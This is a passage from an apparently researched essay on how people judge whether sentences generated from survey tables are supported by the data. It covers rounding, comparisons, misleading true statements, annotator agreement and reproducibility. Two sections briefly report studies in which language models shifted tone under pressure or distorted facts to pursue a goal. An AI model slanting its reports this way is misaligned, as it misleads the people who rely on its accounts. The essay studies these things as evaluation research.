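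A rule that fits better is to accept a number if no other number of the same kind is closer to the table's figure. Among halves, thirds and quarters, two thirds is the closest to both 65% and 70%. Among whole percentages, 3 and 4 are equally close to 3.5, so the rule has to allow ties, although schoolbook rounding would give 4. "37%" fails because 40% is closer to the table's figure. The results depend on which fractions are allowed. With only halves, thirds and quarters, "two thirds" would pass for 59%, but it would fail if fifths were added, because three fifths is closer.

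The instructions don't mention words such as "nearly" and "more than". "Two thirds" is acceptable for 65%, but "more than two thirds" is false. An annotator who has just read that small deviations are fine might accept it anyway.

### Comparisons and calculated numbers

The instructions allow "inferences based on numbers", so a sentence may contain a figure or comparison that is not printed in the table. For example, a sentence may claim that men are more than twice as likely as women to own a home or land, because the ratios in the ownership table are 40/18 = 2.22 for homes and 34/15 = 2.27 for land. The printed percentages are rounded, so the true ratios could be lower, but no lower than 39.5/18.5 = 2.14 and 33.5/15.5 = 2.16. If the men's figure for homes were 37%, the printed ratio would still be above 2, but the true ratio could be as low as 1.97.

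A small change of wording can make this comparison unsupported. "More than twice as many men as women own a home" compares numbers of people, but the table has only percentages. If the percentages applied directly to the 38,948 women and 17,359 men in the survey, about 7,010 women and 6,940 men would own a home. The sentence is probably true of Nigeria as a whole, where the numbers of men and women are similar, but an annotator can't establish that from the table.

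Superlatives take more reading to check. The instructions include this table of total fertility rates in Kenya, rearranged here with several rates to a row and the provinces in alphabetical order. A total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have in her lifetime at current birth rates.

| Section | Children per woman |
|---|---|
| Whole country | 4.6 |
| Residence | Rural 5.2, urban 2.9 |
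| Province | Central 3.4, Coast 4.8, Eastern 4.4, Nairobi 2.8, North Eastern 5.9, Nyanza 5.4, Rift Valley 4.7, Western 5.6 |
| Education | None 6.7, primary incomplete 5.5, primary complete 4.9, secondary or higher 3.1 |

An annotator has to read all eight provincial rates to confirm that North Eastern has the highest fertility of any province. The claim is true only of provinces, because women with no education have a higher rate, 6.7. A table can support a superlative only if it also covers the other candidates. *FreshTab* includes a model's claim that the film *Bird* won the most awards at a festival, based on a table that listed only *Bird*'s awards.

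Averaging group rates can also give the wrong national rate. The mean of the urban and rural rates is 4.05, well below the national 4.6, because the two groups are not the same size. The mean of the eight provincial rates happens to be 4.6, so a system could get the national figure right by the wrong method.

Subtracting rounded numbers can produce a mismatch without anyone making a mistake. For one of TaTA's charts, Gehrmann and colleagues calculate the peak population increase by subtracting the death rate from the birth rate. They print 31.9 − 6.5 = 25.5, but the displayed figures give 25.4. This may be a slip, but if the unrounded rates were 31.94 and 6.46, the difference would be 25.48, which rounds to 25.5. An annotator sees only the rounded figures, so it is reasonable to allow a difference of one in the last digit when a sentence subtracts one rounded number from another. Calculations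 with more numbers need a larger allowance, since eight rates rounded to one decimal place can together be off by 0.4. TaTA's general leniency covers such cases, but the instructions contain no worked example of a calculated number.

### Percentages of whom, and percentages of what

A sentence can give the right percentage but apply it to the wrong group. The ownership table shows that 18% of women own a home. "Women make up 18% of home owners" is a different claim, and the table does not support it. If there were equal numbers of women and men, women would make up 18/58, or 31%, of the owners.

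The instructions also do not cover the difference between percent and percentage points. Men's home ownership (40%) is 22 percentage points, or 122%, higher than women's (18%). "Men are 22% more likely to own a home" would put the men's figure at about 22%, but a hurried annotator who subtracts 18 from 40 will get 22 and may accept the sentence. The same ambiguity affects TaTA's example of an unclear sentence, "The proportion of women declined by 30%". Even if the sentence named the group, a decline from 60% could end at 30% or at 42%.

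Sometimes a sentence changes the group only slightly. One TaTA chart covers children aged 6 to 59 months, whom the survey describes as "under the age of 5". Gehrmann and colleagues treat this as an inference for the reader and do not object to it, although the phrase includes babies under six months, whom the chart excludes. This is a kind of rounding, but the instructions allow leniency only for numbers. "Adult women" is a looser fit for women aged 15 to 49, since it drops the teenagers and adds women aged 50 and over, and an annotator would have to decide alone whether to accept it.

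Annotators never saw some information about groups, because the people who transcribed the charts were told to leave out footnotes and their symbols. If a footnote limited a figure to married women, for example, a sentence about all women would look fully supported.

*Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026) reports a common error in language models' calculations. When data has separate entries for "male", "female" and "total", models often fail to filter out the overlapping entries and so count the same people twice.

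### Comments, associations and causes

TaTA's instructions accept "the result merits further study" but reject "Two men claimed that the results merit further study". They also reject a sentence that links Kenya's fertility differences to disparities in education and in the knowledge and use of family planning, because the table does not show that these disparities explain the differences.

This last explanation is too broad. "Closely associated with" is weaker than a claim about causes, and the table's education section shows fertility falling with each step up in education, from 6.7 to 3.1. "More educated women have fewer children" would therefore be attributable. The rejected sentence still fails, because the table contains nothing about family planning. If "these differentials" are the differences between provinces, the table does not support the part about education either, since it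 does not show how educated the women in each province are. But an annotator who took the example to mean that associations are never attributable would reject good sentences.

All three verdicts fit one principle, that a sentence may add a comment but not a fact that other evidence could prove wrong. No survey could refute "the result merits further study", but evidence could show that the two men never said what the sentence attributes to them, or that family planning has little to do with the provincial differences.

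In a pilot study of advertisements, van Deemter takes a similar approach. He encourages annotators to overlook remarks like "This place has an amazing atmosphere", because they would be difficult to prove false in court. But he points out that annotators are then judging whether a text is true instead of whether it follows from its input. The same objection applies to TaTA. Nobody would say "According to the table, the result merits further study", so the comment should fail under the strict definition of attribution.

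Comments are also hard to separate from facts. "Significantly more men than women own a home" may mean only that the gap is large, or it may mean that the gap passed a statistical test, which nobody can check without the sample sizes. *Atomic Reasoning for Scientific Table Claim Verification* (2025) avoided this problem in its benchmark by discouraging the model that wrote the claims from using vague wording such as "significantly better". Annotators who judge a system's output cannot control its wording.

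Accepting comments has a drawback, because a comment can depend on how the request is framed. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, collected 480 responses in which language models interpreted data, varying both the framing of the request and the pattern in the data. They scored factual errors separately from correct claims made in the wrong tone. A critical framing led to defensive, heavily hedged writing whatever the data showed. A framing that pushed for a significant result changed the tone only when the data were ambiguous. Tone shifted far more widely than factual content. A TaTA annotator could accept both a confident and an anxious account of the same table, and the scores would not show the difference.

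### Supported sentences that mislead

"Kenyan women in towns, and in Nairobi, have fewer than three children on average" is correct, since the averages are 2.9 and 2.8. A reader could easily conclude that fertility in Kenya is low, although the national rate is 4.6. Van Deemter borrows a definition of such half-truths from work on the logic of lying, where the speaker says something true and the hearer infers something false from it. He also describes withheld information, as when a weather forecast omits a hurricane and listeners assume there will not be one.

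Selection is only one way to mislead with true statements. *JANUS* (2026), a study of how language models distort facts in pursuit of a goal, draws on older psychological research showing that framing, the order of arguments and numerical precision also affect how people interpret information. "Nearly one in five women owns a home" and "82% of women do not own a home" both describe an ownership rate of 18%, but the first sounds more hopeful. "Men are 2.22 times as likely to own a home" suggests a precise measurement, but the percentages behind it are rounded, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 2.14 to 2.31.

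TaTA's instructions do not cover such sentences. Annotators judge whether the information is "in accordance with the data", and in all of these examples it is. AIS annotators are told to reject misleading wording, so they could reach the opposite verdict. In *FreshTab*, annotators could mark a passage as misleading instead of incorrect, and across the three sets of tables they judged, they marked 234 passages as misleading and 795 as incorrect. Misleading passages are therefore common enough to matter, though their true share is uncertain because *FreshTab* reports that some annotators used the two labels interchangeably.

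### Questions 3 and 4: how much of the table a sentence uses

If a sentence passes TaTA's first two tests, the annotator also records how many cells it covers (question 3) and whether writing it requires reasoning or comparing several cells (question 4). These answers measure how demanding the sentence was to write and don't affect whether it passes.

For question 3, annotators count row and column headers as well as values, but not the title or unit of measure. If a sentence compares values, they count all the values compared, even those the sentence does not mention. In the worked example, a sentence about the Kenyan table says that fertility is lowest in Nairobi, followed by Central, and highest in North Eastern. The official answer is 12, made up of eight provincial rates, the section heading "Province" and the names of the three provinces mentioned. The answer to question 4 is yes, because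 "lowest" and "highest" require a comparison.

Other counts would be defensible. Counting only the names and rates in the sentence gives 6, and counting all eight provinces' names gives 17. Question 4 can also be ambiguous. "Only 18% of women own a house" restates one value, but "only" suggests a comparison, perhaps with men or with what the reader expects.

Gehrmann and colleagues report that over 75% of attributable sentences required reasoning over several cells. The sentences used about seven or eight cells on average, whether a person or a model had written them. But annotators found reasoning in 27% of the attributable French references and 100% of the Yorùbá ones, although the languages share the same tables. The researchers attribute such variation to annotators understanding the instructions differently, and they advise against comparing languages. The overall figure is good evidence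 that most TaTA sentences do more than copy a number, but it doesn't measure precisely how many do.

### Types of logical operation

A yes or no answer to question 4 does not show what kind of reasoning a sentence needs. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) sorted this reasoning into types in *Logical Natural Language Generation from Open-Domain Tables*. They built LogicNLG, a corpus of about 37,000 short sentences that people wrote about 7,392 Wikipedia tables. Every sentence had to require some inference, such as "Canada obtained 1 more gold medal than Mexico", which has to be worked out, rather than "Canada has got 3 gold medals", which restates a cell. The nine most frequent types include superlatives, counts, comparisons, averages, and sums or differences. *Logic2Text* (2020) has seven types, including "majority", and *FreshTab* has nine, including negation and "all". The examples below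 apply the main types to the Kenyan fertility table.

| Operation | True sentence | Rates to check |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Rural women have more children than urban women. | 2 |
| Negation | Central's rate is not above the national rate. | 2 |
| Superlative | North Eastern has the highest rate of any province. | 8 |
| Ordinal | Western has the second-highest rate of any province. | 8 |
| Count | Three provinces have rates above 5. | 8 |
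| Only | Nairobi is the only province with a rate below 3. | 8 |
| All | Every province has a rate above 2.5. | 8 |
| Average | The mean of the provincial rates is 4.6. | 8 |
| Majority | Most provinces have rates above the national rate. | 9 |

Eida and colleagues give "all" and "most" exact conditions by defining them as relations between two sets, such as the provinces (R) and the places with above-average fertility (S). "All R are S" is true if every member of R is in S, and "most R are S" is true if |R ∩ S| > ½|R|. Five of the eight provinces are above 4.6, so the majority sentence in the table is true. "Most Kenyan women live in provinces with above-average fertility" is about the number of women, not provinces, and the table does not show how many women live in each province. A row in a table of percentages or rates usually represents a group of people, so an annotator has to notice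 whether a sentence is about the number of rows or the number of people.

These operations were difficult for early neural models partly because the models generated text from left to right without computing anything first. To write "Colombia has 2 more silver medals than Canada", a model had to produce the 2 before the words that determine it. In 2020 Chen and colleagues found that only slightly over 20% of the sentences sampled from their best model, which was based on GPT-2, were fully correct. The model did best on the order of events and on comparing or relating two entities, did worse on sentences with "only" and "unique", and could not handle averages and sums.

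Models that reason before they answer can do the calculation first, and results have improved. On *FreshTab*'s most varied set of tables, annotators in 2025 marked about 30 to 38% of each open model's sentences as incorrect or misleading. It is less clear which operations cause the remaining errors. When the researchers told models which operation to use, TAPEX, the automatic checker, accepted only 48 to 63% of the negations and 55 to 74% of the "all" sentences on those tables, against 80 to 92% of the superlatives. But its verdicts barely correlated with the annotators', and when the researchers read the outputs themselves, they found that numerical operations tended to be less accurate. The operations were also assigned at random, so a model might have had to write an "all" sentence about a table whose rows had nothing interesting in common.

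*Logic-Level Evaluation of Logical Table-to-Text Generation* (Trigg, Hougen and Bilal, 2026) found the same instability with frontier models. Changing the verifier or the type of logic could substantially alter the conclusions and the ranking of the models. The models also often wrote a faithful sentence but failed to identify the operation it used, so a model's own label is a poor guide to what an annotator should check.

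For current models, choosing the right part of the data may be harder than calculating with it. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (2026) tests whether models can turn a question into a database query. Claude 5 used the wrong aggregation, such as a sum instead of an average, in 8.6% of its queries, and GPT 6 did so in 4.6%. Claude 5 left out a necessary dimension (a category by which the statistics are broken down) in 19.0% of queries and GPT 6 in 17.7%. They added an unwanted dimension in 20.6% and 14.2% of queries, respectively. Describing a table already in view is a different task, with far fewer categories to choose from, but the results still suggest that annotators should check which group a figure describes as carefully as they check the arithmetic.

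## How consistently people judge, and how much detail to ask of them

Annotators have to settle many of these hard cases alone, so two careful people can judge the same sentence differently. Researchers measure how often that happens to decide how much to trust the judgments, and the result depends a good deal on the statistic they choose.

### Three measures of agreement

Pairwise agreement is the share of annotator pairs that gave the same answer about the same sentence. If four of five annotators accept a sentence and one rejects it, six of the ten pairs agree, or 60%.

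Some of that agreement is due to chance, which Krippendorff's alpha corrects for with the formula α = 1 − D_o/D_e. D_o is the observed share of disagreeing pairs, and D_e is the share expected if the same answers were shuffled at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

F1 measures how well an annotator's answers match a standard, such as the majority answer. One answer, say "yes", counts as positive. Precision is the share of the annotator's yeses that match the standard, recall is the share of the standard's yeses that the annotator also gave, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

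Suppose two annotators each judge 100 sentences from a system with mixed accuracy and 100 from a system that is nearly always right. We calculate F1 by treating the second annotator's answers as correct.

| | Mixed system | Nearly always right |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 46 | 90 |
| Both say no | 46 | 2 |
| They disagree | 8 | 8 |
| Pairwise agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Expected disagreement (D_e) | 0.50 | 0.11 |
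| Alpha | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| F1 with "yes" as positive | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| F1 with "no" as positive | 0.92 | 0.33 |

For the second system, 188 of the 200 answers are yes, so annotators who answered at random in that proportion would agree 89% of the time. Of the ten sentences that at least one annotator rejected, both rejected only two. This disagreement is visible in alpha but not in pairwise agreement, or in F1 if "yes" is the positive answer.

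*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* reports a milder case of high agreement with low alpha. When people judged whether answers in conversations about Wikipedia topics were interpretable, 93% of pairs agreed but alpha was only 0.60. The majority accepted at least 98% of the responses from four of the five sources, which left little room for agreement to exceed chance.

### Nine annotators, five to a sentence

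Rashkin and colleagues employed nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad, all native speakers of Indian English without a background in linguistics. In a pilot of 50 to 100 items, the annotators had to write down a reason for every rating. The researchers used these reasons to find common mistakes and revised the instructions to address them. Later they checked some of the ratings, ruled on difficult cases the annotators had collected, and added the recurring ones to the guidelines.

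A project lead from the annotators' team also audited finished work. The lead checked 26% of the 7,242 ToTTo judgements and rated their quality at 96%. The conversational tasks scored 99%, but on a sample of only 4%. Rashkin and colleagues noticed that larger samples gave lower scores, and they consider the ToTTo score the most representative.

Five annotators judged each ToTTo sentence. Pairwise agreement was 95% for interpretability and 92% for attribution, with alphas of 0.84 and 0.74. An alpha of 0.74 means that annotators disagreed about attribution roughly a quarter as often as chance would predict. Across the study's four datasets, alpha for attribution stayed between 0.69 and 0.79, while alpha for interpretability ranged from 0.46 on news summaries to 0.91 on one set of conversational answers. Agreement on attribution may have varied less because annotators can check a sentence against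 its source.

Annotation also got faster. A table item took an average of 325 seconds in the pilot, 238 when full annotation began and 194 by the end. The first drop came mostly from no longer typing reasons, so practice explains only the second, a drop of about 19%. If these times are for one annotator, five annotators together spent about 16 minutes on each sentence, and the 1,200 ToTTo sentences would have taken over 300 hours.

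Annotators who train together can learn the same lenient habits, so they can agree with one another and still be wrong. To check for this, two of the researchers acted as experts and rated 50 news summaries and 50 conversational answers, first separately and then by discussion. They were stricter than the annotators. On the conversational answers, the annotators' alpha for interpretability was 0.91 with one another but 0.54 with the experts. On the summaries, it was −0.04 with the experts, even though 60% of the judgments matched. The annotators accepted one summary about how anyone can improve their "tasting skills" in four hours, although it leaves out what they would be tasting.

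Agreement with the experts on attribution was higher, with alphas of 0.61 and 0.54. The experts rated no tables, however, so the ToTTo figures show that the annotators applied the rules consistently, but not whether they were too lenient.

### One annotator per sentence in TaTA

Gehrmann and colleagues had only one annotator judge each sentence so that they could cover more sentences, so there is no figure for agreement between annotators. They refined the instructions through several rounds of piloting with the annotators, and compared some of the annotators' judgements with their own. In that comparison, the annotators' F1 was 0.90 for references and 0.91 for model outputs.

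These figures suggest that annotators and researchers mostly read the rules in the same way, but the figures are hard to interpret further because Gehrmann and colleagues don't say which question they cover, which answer counts as positive or how many sentences were compared. An F1 of 0.90 would mean about ten wrong verdicts in a hundred if half the sentences deserved to pass, but an annotator who accepted everything would also score 0.90 if 82% deserved to pass. This problem matters most for the understandability question, which nearly all the English references passed.

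It's also unclear which languages the comparison covered. Gehrmann and colleagues thank five other people for vetting the translations into Hausa, Arabic, Yorùbá, Swahili and Igbo, so Gehrmann's team may not have been able to rate sentences in those languages.

One annotator's verdict is weak evidence that a particular sentence is correct or incorrect. If annotators each misjudged 10% of sentences independently, a majority of three would be wrong 2.8% of the time and a majority of five 0.9%. Extra annotators still help in practice, although their mistakes are less independent because they can all misread the same unclear rule.

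Annotator errors affect averages over hundreds of sentences less than they affect verdicts on single sentences. If two systems are right 60% and 40% of the time and annotators flip one verdict in ten at random, the measured rates would be 58% and 42%. The gap would be smaller, but the systems would rank in the same order.

Gehrmann and colleagues advise against comparing results between languages. All the annotators received their instructions in English, but their answers about reasoning showed that different teams understood them differently. If one team accepts "adult women" for women aged 15–49 and another rejects it, the first team's language will get a higher score for equally good sentences. Comparing models within a language is safer because the same leniency applies to every system, though an annotator who tolerates vague comments will still favour a system that writes many of them.

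TaTA's tables are parallel across languages, so each team could judge translations of the same 50 sentences, some of them deliberately wrong. The researchers could then estimate directly how strict each team was.

### Marking every error

Yes/no verdicts don't show what is wrong with a sentence. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, asked annotators to mark each error, classify it and supply a correction. Three annotators checked each of 21 computer-written basketball stories, which averaged 289 words. The majority of annotators agreed on 418 errors, about 20 per story.

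The invented examples below show how the main error types would look in descriptions of the ownership table. The counts are from the basketball stories.

| Type | Example | Errors | All three annotators agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "**16%** of women own a home" | 184 | 67% |
| Name | "18% of women in **Ghana** own a home" | 105 | 71% |
| Word | "Women are **likelier** than men to own a home" | 80 | 36% |
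| Context | "18% of women own a home, and **34% own land**" | 19 | 37% |
| Not checkable | "Women **worry** about owning so little land" | 6 | 17% |

Three more errors were of other types, and the annotators could not agree on a type for the remaining 21. Fleiss' kappa, another statistic that corrects for chance, was 0.79 for classifying errors, but Thomson and Reiter calculated it after correcting annotations that broke the instructions. For example, some annotators had marked a wrong score such as "30-20" as one error when the rules required two.

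In Thomson and Reiter's protocol, unlike TaTA's, annotators mark statements that are untrue in the world, whether or not they are in the data. One system wrote that the Phoenix Suns would play next in Boston, although it had no information about upcoming games. If the guess had been right, it would not have counted as an error, even though it was not attributable to the data. Thomson and Reiter argue that users care about truth, and that people who know the subject find truth easier to judge.

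Each story cost about US$30 in payments and fees and took half an hour of a researcher's time. Three annotators each spent roughly 25 minutes on it. With perhaps a dozen sentences per story, that is about six minutes of annotation per sentence, less than the estimate for ToTTo. Detailed marking is therefore not always slower, especially when many sentences describe the same data.

### The 2021 shared task

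Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, invited other teams to find cheaper ways to detect the same kinds of errors. They had 90 stories annotated using the 2020 method and kept 30 of them, containing 622 errors, as a test set.

The best entry, from a team at Laval University, combined software with one human annotator. The software used rules and classifiers to highlight possible errors, and the annotator then went through the text with the highlights visible. Together they found 84% of the mistakes, and 88% of what they marked was a real mistake. The software alone found 50% of the mistakes, and only a third of its marks were correct. The best fully automatic entry found 69%, and 76% of its marks were correct.

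None of the automatic entries found any context errors. They all missed the same 84 of the 622 mistakes, including 26 in comparisons between teams, such as a claim that one team had been "out-scoring" another 28–28. Another 14 were in phrases like "the only other player to reach double figures", which require checking every other player. These programs predate today's language models, so their scores are out of date, but the same kinds of comparison come up constantly in survey tables.

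People also disagreed about where an error was. One sentence credited a player called Dwyane Dragic with a set of statistics. Two annotators corrected the name to Goran Dragic, which led to seven corrections in all, while the third changed it to Lou Williams and made nine. The rule was to make as few corrections as possible, but annotators cannot easily check every possible set of corrections.

### Detail against disagreement

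The same thing can happen with a short sentence about a table. An annotator could correct "Women are more than twice as likely as men to own a home" by swapping "women" and "men", or by replacing "more than twice" with "less than half". Two annotators who chose different repairs would agree that the sentence is wrong but mark none of the same words.

Agreement on spans, the marked stretches of text, is awkward to measure. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) point out that basic kappa statistics need a fixed list of items, whereas annotators can mark any number of spans in any position. They use a version of F1 that gives partial credit for overlapping spans. The "hard" form counts an overlap only if the error types match, while the "soft" form ignores error type. Because F1 gives no credit when both annotators correctly mark nothing, they add a score for texts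 that at least one annotator left unmarked. It is 1 if both found no errors, and 1/(1 + *n*) if one found none and the other found *n*.

Recent agreement figures between people are low:

| Source | Texts | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidtová and colleagues | Hotel highlights, from longer and shorter descriptions | F1, same place and type | 0.20 and 0.11 |
| Schmidtová and colleagues | The same | F1, same place | 0.34 and 0.28 |
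| Song and colleagues | Descriptions of data in several domains | Alpha, word by word | 0.37 |
| *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* | Translations | F1 for each error category | At most 0.36 |

The hotel figures come from *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), and the translation figures from *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026). These figures and ToTTo's alpha of 0.74 are different statistics for different texts, so they are not directly comparable. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that people find it much easier to agree that a sentence is wrong than to agree on which words are wrong.

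Error spans can be useful even when annotators have low agreement on them. Song and colleagues' annotators agreed closely on the total errors for each system, and the researchers conclude that the fuzzy span boundaries did not undermine the ranking of models. Developers can also learn from a marked error even if someone else would have marked the next word. But using spans to decide whether a sentence is error-free would be risky. In the translation study, F1 for identifying error-free segments was 0.18 or less.

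For single-sentence table descriptions, the safest design is probably to ask several people for a yes/no verdict, then ask those who said no to mark and correct the problem. This would give a pass rate and a record of what went wrong in the sentences that failed.

### Can annotators really check the table?

Human judgement is the usual standard for testing metrics because people can check a sentence against the table. This assumes that they pay attention, can do the arithmetic, understand the language and follow the same rules.

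Attention is the easiest of these to test, and unscreened workers do poorly. Of 18 people who tried Thomson and Reiter's qualifying exercise, ten made no effort and four failed to find the required 70% of the known errors. Even among the three annotators who did the main work, one had marked nothing for about a quarter of the errors that a majority assigned to the same type, usually by oversight.

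Schmidtová and colleagues recruited 124 crowdworkers with good records, ran three pilots and offered a bonus for passing two attention checks. In one check, the text said a Dubai hotel had views across the Hudson River, which is in New York. Only 24% of the workers passed, and experts who reviewed a sample of the marked spans found that slightly over half contained no error. The researchers suspect that workers marked facts as wrong when they couldn't quickly find them in a long description. Careless annotators can therefore make a system look better or worse than it is. The researchers, who spent almost £800 on the campaign, concluded that crowdworkers are unsuitable for long inputs that call for subjective judgement. TaTA's tables are mostly small, which should make checking easier.

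There is less evidence about arithmetic. Thomson and Reiter's qualifying exercise tested it only indirectly, by asking people to find errors. Their annotators all agreed on 67% of number errors but 36% of word errors. Some word errors, such as misuse of "double-double", depend on a calculation, because a player must reach ten in exactly two of five statistics. Others involve vague words like "strong", so numeracy alone can't explain the difference. A few test items on percentages, percentage points and rounded differences would show whether survey annotators can do the arithmetic the task requires.

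Language skill includes the vocabulary of the subject. The three basketball annotators all watched or played the game regularly. Thomson and Reiter tried adding a glossary, but it didn't always help, because people who thought they already knew a word might not look it up. A fluent Hausa speaker could similarly misread "total fertility rate" as births per year. Thomson and Reiter doubt that crowdworkers can annotate specialised texts such as medical ones, and suggest hiring annotators instead.

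Shared instructions work best when researchers keep revising them in response to mistakes, as Rashkin and colleagues did. TaTA's annotators also did pilot rounds, but still diverged between languages. The case for human judgement is therefore much stronger when a trained group checks the same sentences than when one person with access to the table does. Skilled crowdworkers also make mistakes, and Kasner and colleagues found that language models made errors at a similar rate.

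### When another laboratory repeats the evaluation

Agreement within one team doesn't show whether another team would get the same result. ReproHum, a UK-funded project, tested this by having partner laboratories repeat published human evaluations using materials from the original researchers. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) brings together results from three years of this work.

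They use CV* to measure how much scores changed. CV* is a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) corrected for small samples. They call a value up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium and anything higher poor. They also check whether the systems ranked in the same order.

In one evaluation, people counted the facts in generated texts that the data supported or contradicted. The supported counts had a CV* of 11.9 and the contradicted counts 84.8. But when counts are low, even small differences produce a high CV*. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) describes a count of repetitions in data-to-text outputs with a CV* of 149.7. For three of the six systems, the original count was zero and the new one was between 9 and 13, which gives a CV* of 199.4 each time. The new annotators also found about twice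 as many repetitions in the two worst systems, 156 instead of 79 and 84 instead of 41. Yet the two sets of scores correlated at 0.99. Absolute error rates can therefore depend heavily on who is counting, even if the ranking of systems stays largely the same.

Sometimes a repeated evaluation also fails to reproduce the ranking of the systems. In a study of generated scientific definitions, two evaluators who could search the internet judged whether each definition contained an error. In the original evaluation, both found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the definitions from three systems. In the repeat, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, with no clear order.

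Repeating an evaluation once may not settle whether its results are reproducible. In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) had people rank explanations of fact-checking verdicts by how well they covered the important points, and the results supported the original conclusions. But when a second laboratory repeated the experiment, it confirmed only one of the three pairwise rankings. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) reports a repeat evaluation of a program that detects translation errors. The results supported the main claims but showed some discrepancies, even though the data, interface and guidelines were the same.

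Scores tended to be more repeatable with more evaluators, simpler questions and fewer answer options. When sixty people rated clarity, the CV* was 3.4. Belz and colleagues' list includes neither TaTA nor the AIS study, so nobody in that programme has tested whether another team would reproduce the pass rates of either. Both use yes/no questions, which is encouraging, but the study of scientific definitions did too, and that was not enough to make its scores repeatable with only two evaluators and a difficult factual question.

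## What the judgements showed about systems and about human-written descriptions

In TaTA's 2022 results, annotators found 44% of the sentences from mT5-XXL, a 13-billion-parameter model, both understandable and attributable to the table. The references, which came from published survey reports or translations of them, passed both tests only 53% of the time. One annotator judged each sentence, so small differences between pass rates mean little, but these main results are clear enough.

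### Where the sentences failed

The figures below are averages of the results that Gehrmann and colleagues report for eight languages.

| | Not understandable | Understandable but not attributable | Both (U+A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mT5-small | 82% | 14% | 3% |
| mT5-small with extra African-language text | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| mT5-XXL | 26% | 30% | 44% |
| References | 15% | 32% | 53% |

Most of the sentences from the two small models were not understandable. Extra training on African languages raised the understandable share from 18% to 26%, but the tables supported almost none of the additional understandable sentences. The training seems to have improved the model's ability to write in the languages more than its ability to read tables.

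The gap between mT5-XXL and the references comes almost entirely from understandability. Among the sentences they understood, annotators judged 59% of the model's and 62% of the references to be attributable. The model's unattributable sentences are probably more harmful, though, because a survey writer who adds a fact from elsewhere in the report is usually right, while a model that has only the table is more likely to be wrong. TaTA's judgements don't distinguish between these two cases.

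mT5-XXL rarely produced complete nonsense. Some of its sentences were empty generalisations in the style of a survey report, such as one about an early start to family formation being "very similar to the typical pattern". Others were clumsy. One said that women were "least likely to own a home alone or jointly", compared "with 34% of men". Gehrmann and colleagues treat the reasoning as correct and the wording as the problem. If the sentence describes the ownership table, it is also wrong, because 34% is the share of men who own land.

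The researchers also read 50 English samples to see which parts of the source the sentences drew on. About a third of the references used the title's wording, and 43% used the unit of measure. mT5-XXL's sentences used the title's wording in 54% of cases and the unit in 25%. This could be a weakness, since the unit often specifies whom a percentage describes, and a sentence based only on the title can describe the wrong group even when its topic is right.

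### Reading the results by language

The attributable share in each language is the share of understandable sentences that are also attributable, so the U+A rate is the understandable share times the attributable share. For mT5-XXL in English, that is 0.87 × 0.47 = 0.41.

| Language | mT5-XXL: understandable | mT5-XXL: attributable | mT5-XXL: U+A | References: understandable | References: attributable | References: U+A |
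|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| English | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| French | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Hausa | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Igbo | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Portuguese | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Swahili | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
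| Yorùbá | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The eight products for mT5-XXL average 0.44, which matches the overall figure. The model had a higher attributable share than the references in French and Swahili, but more of its sentences had already failed the first test, and its U+A rate is below the references' in every language. The gaps of six and three points in attributable share could also be chance, since annotators judged at most about 190 tables in each language.

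The attributable share is even less reliable for the small models. mT5-small scored 0.59 in Igbo, higher than mT5-XXL in English, but only a tenth of its Igbo sentences were understandable. Its score is therefore based on about twenty sentences at most, and its U+A rate in Igbo was 6%.

Igbo and Yorùbá also show why Gehrmann and colleagues advise against comparing languages. The Igbo annotators rejected 35% of the references as not understandable, then judged 95% of the rest attributable. The Yorùbá annotators rejected only 3% as not understandable, then judged 55% of the rest attributable. Both groups judged descriptions of the same tables, and an accurate translation should not change what a table supports. Poor Igbo translations could explain some of the early rejections, or the Igbo annotators may have used the first question to reject vague sentences that the Yorùbá annotators rejected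 at the second. The U+A rates, 62% and 53%, are much closer together than the attributable shares, so the product is less sensitive to which question annotators use to reject a vague sentence.

### Why published sentences fail

Gehrmann and colleagues found that references mostly failed on attribution because they contained unclear referring expressions or information missing from the chart. The survey writers wrote for readers who had the chart, the rest of the paragraph and the whole report, and did not intend their sentences to stand alone beside a table.

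The paper's examples are two of the ownership table's references. One begins "In comparison, men are more than twice as likely", and the other uses "also", so both depend on the previous sentence, which is about women. These are odd choices, because the numbers are correct and both sentences should pass under the written instructions. Either some annotators were stricter than the instructions or these are poor examples of the problem.

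Added information is a clearer fault. The sentence linking Kenya's fertility differences to family planning presumably made sense in a report with a chapter on that subject. A place name can also count as added information. A strict annotator would have to reject the English reference that begins "In Nigeria, young women with low empowerment" if neither the table nor its title named the country.

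These failures show that a sentence can be good in a report and still be a bad example of what someone could write from the table alone. They don't mean that the survey reports are inaccurate.

### Cleaner references in ToTTo

ToTTo's makers removed unsupported material from its references, and the results are better. The figures below come from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, in which annotators judged 200 sentences from each source. The last column is the product of the first two.

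| | Interpretable | Attributable, if interpretable | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
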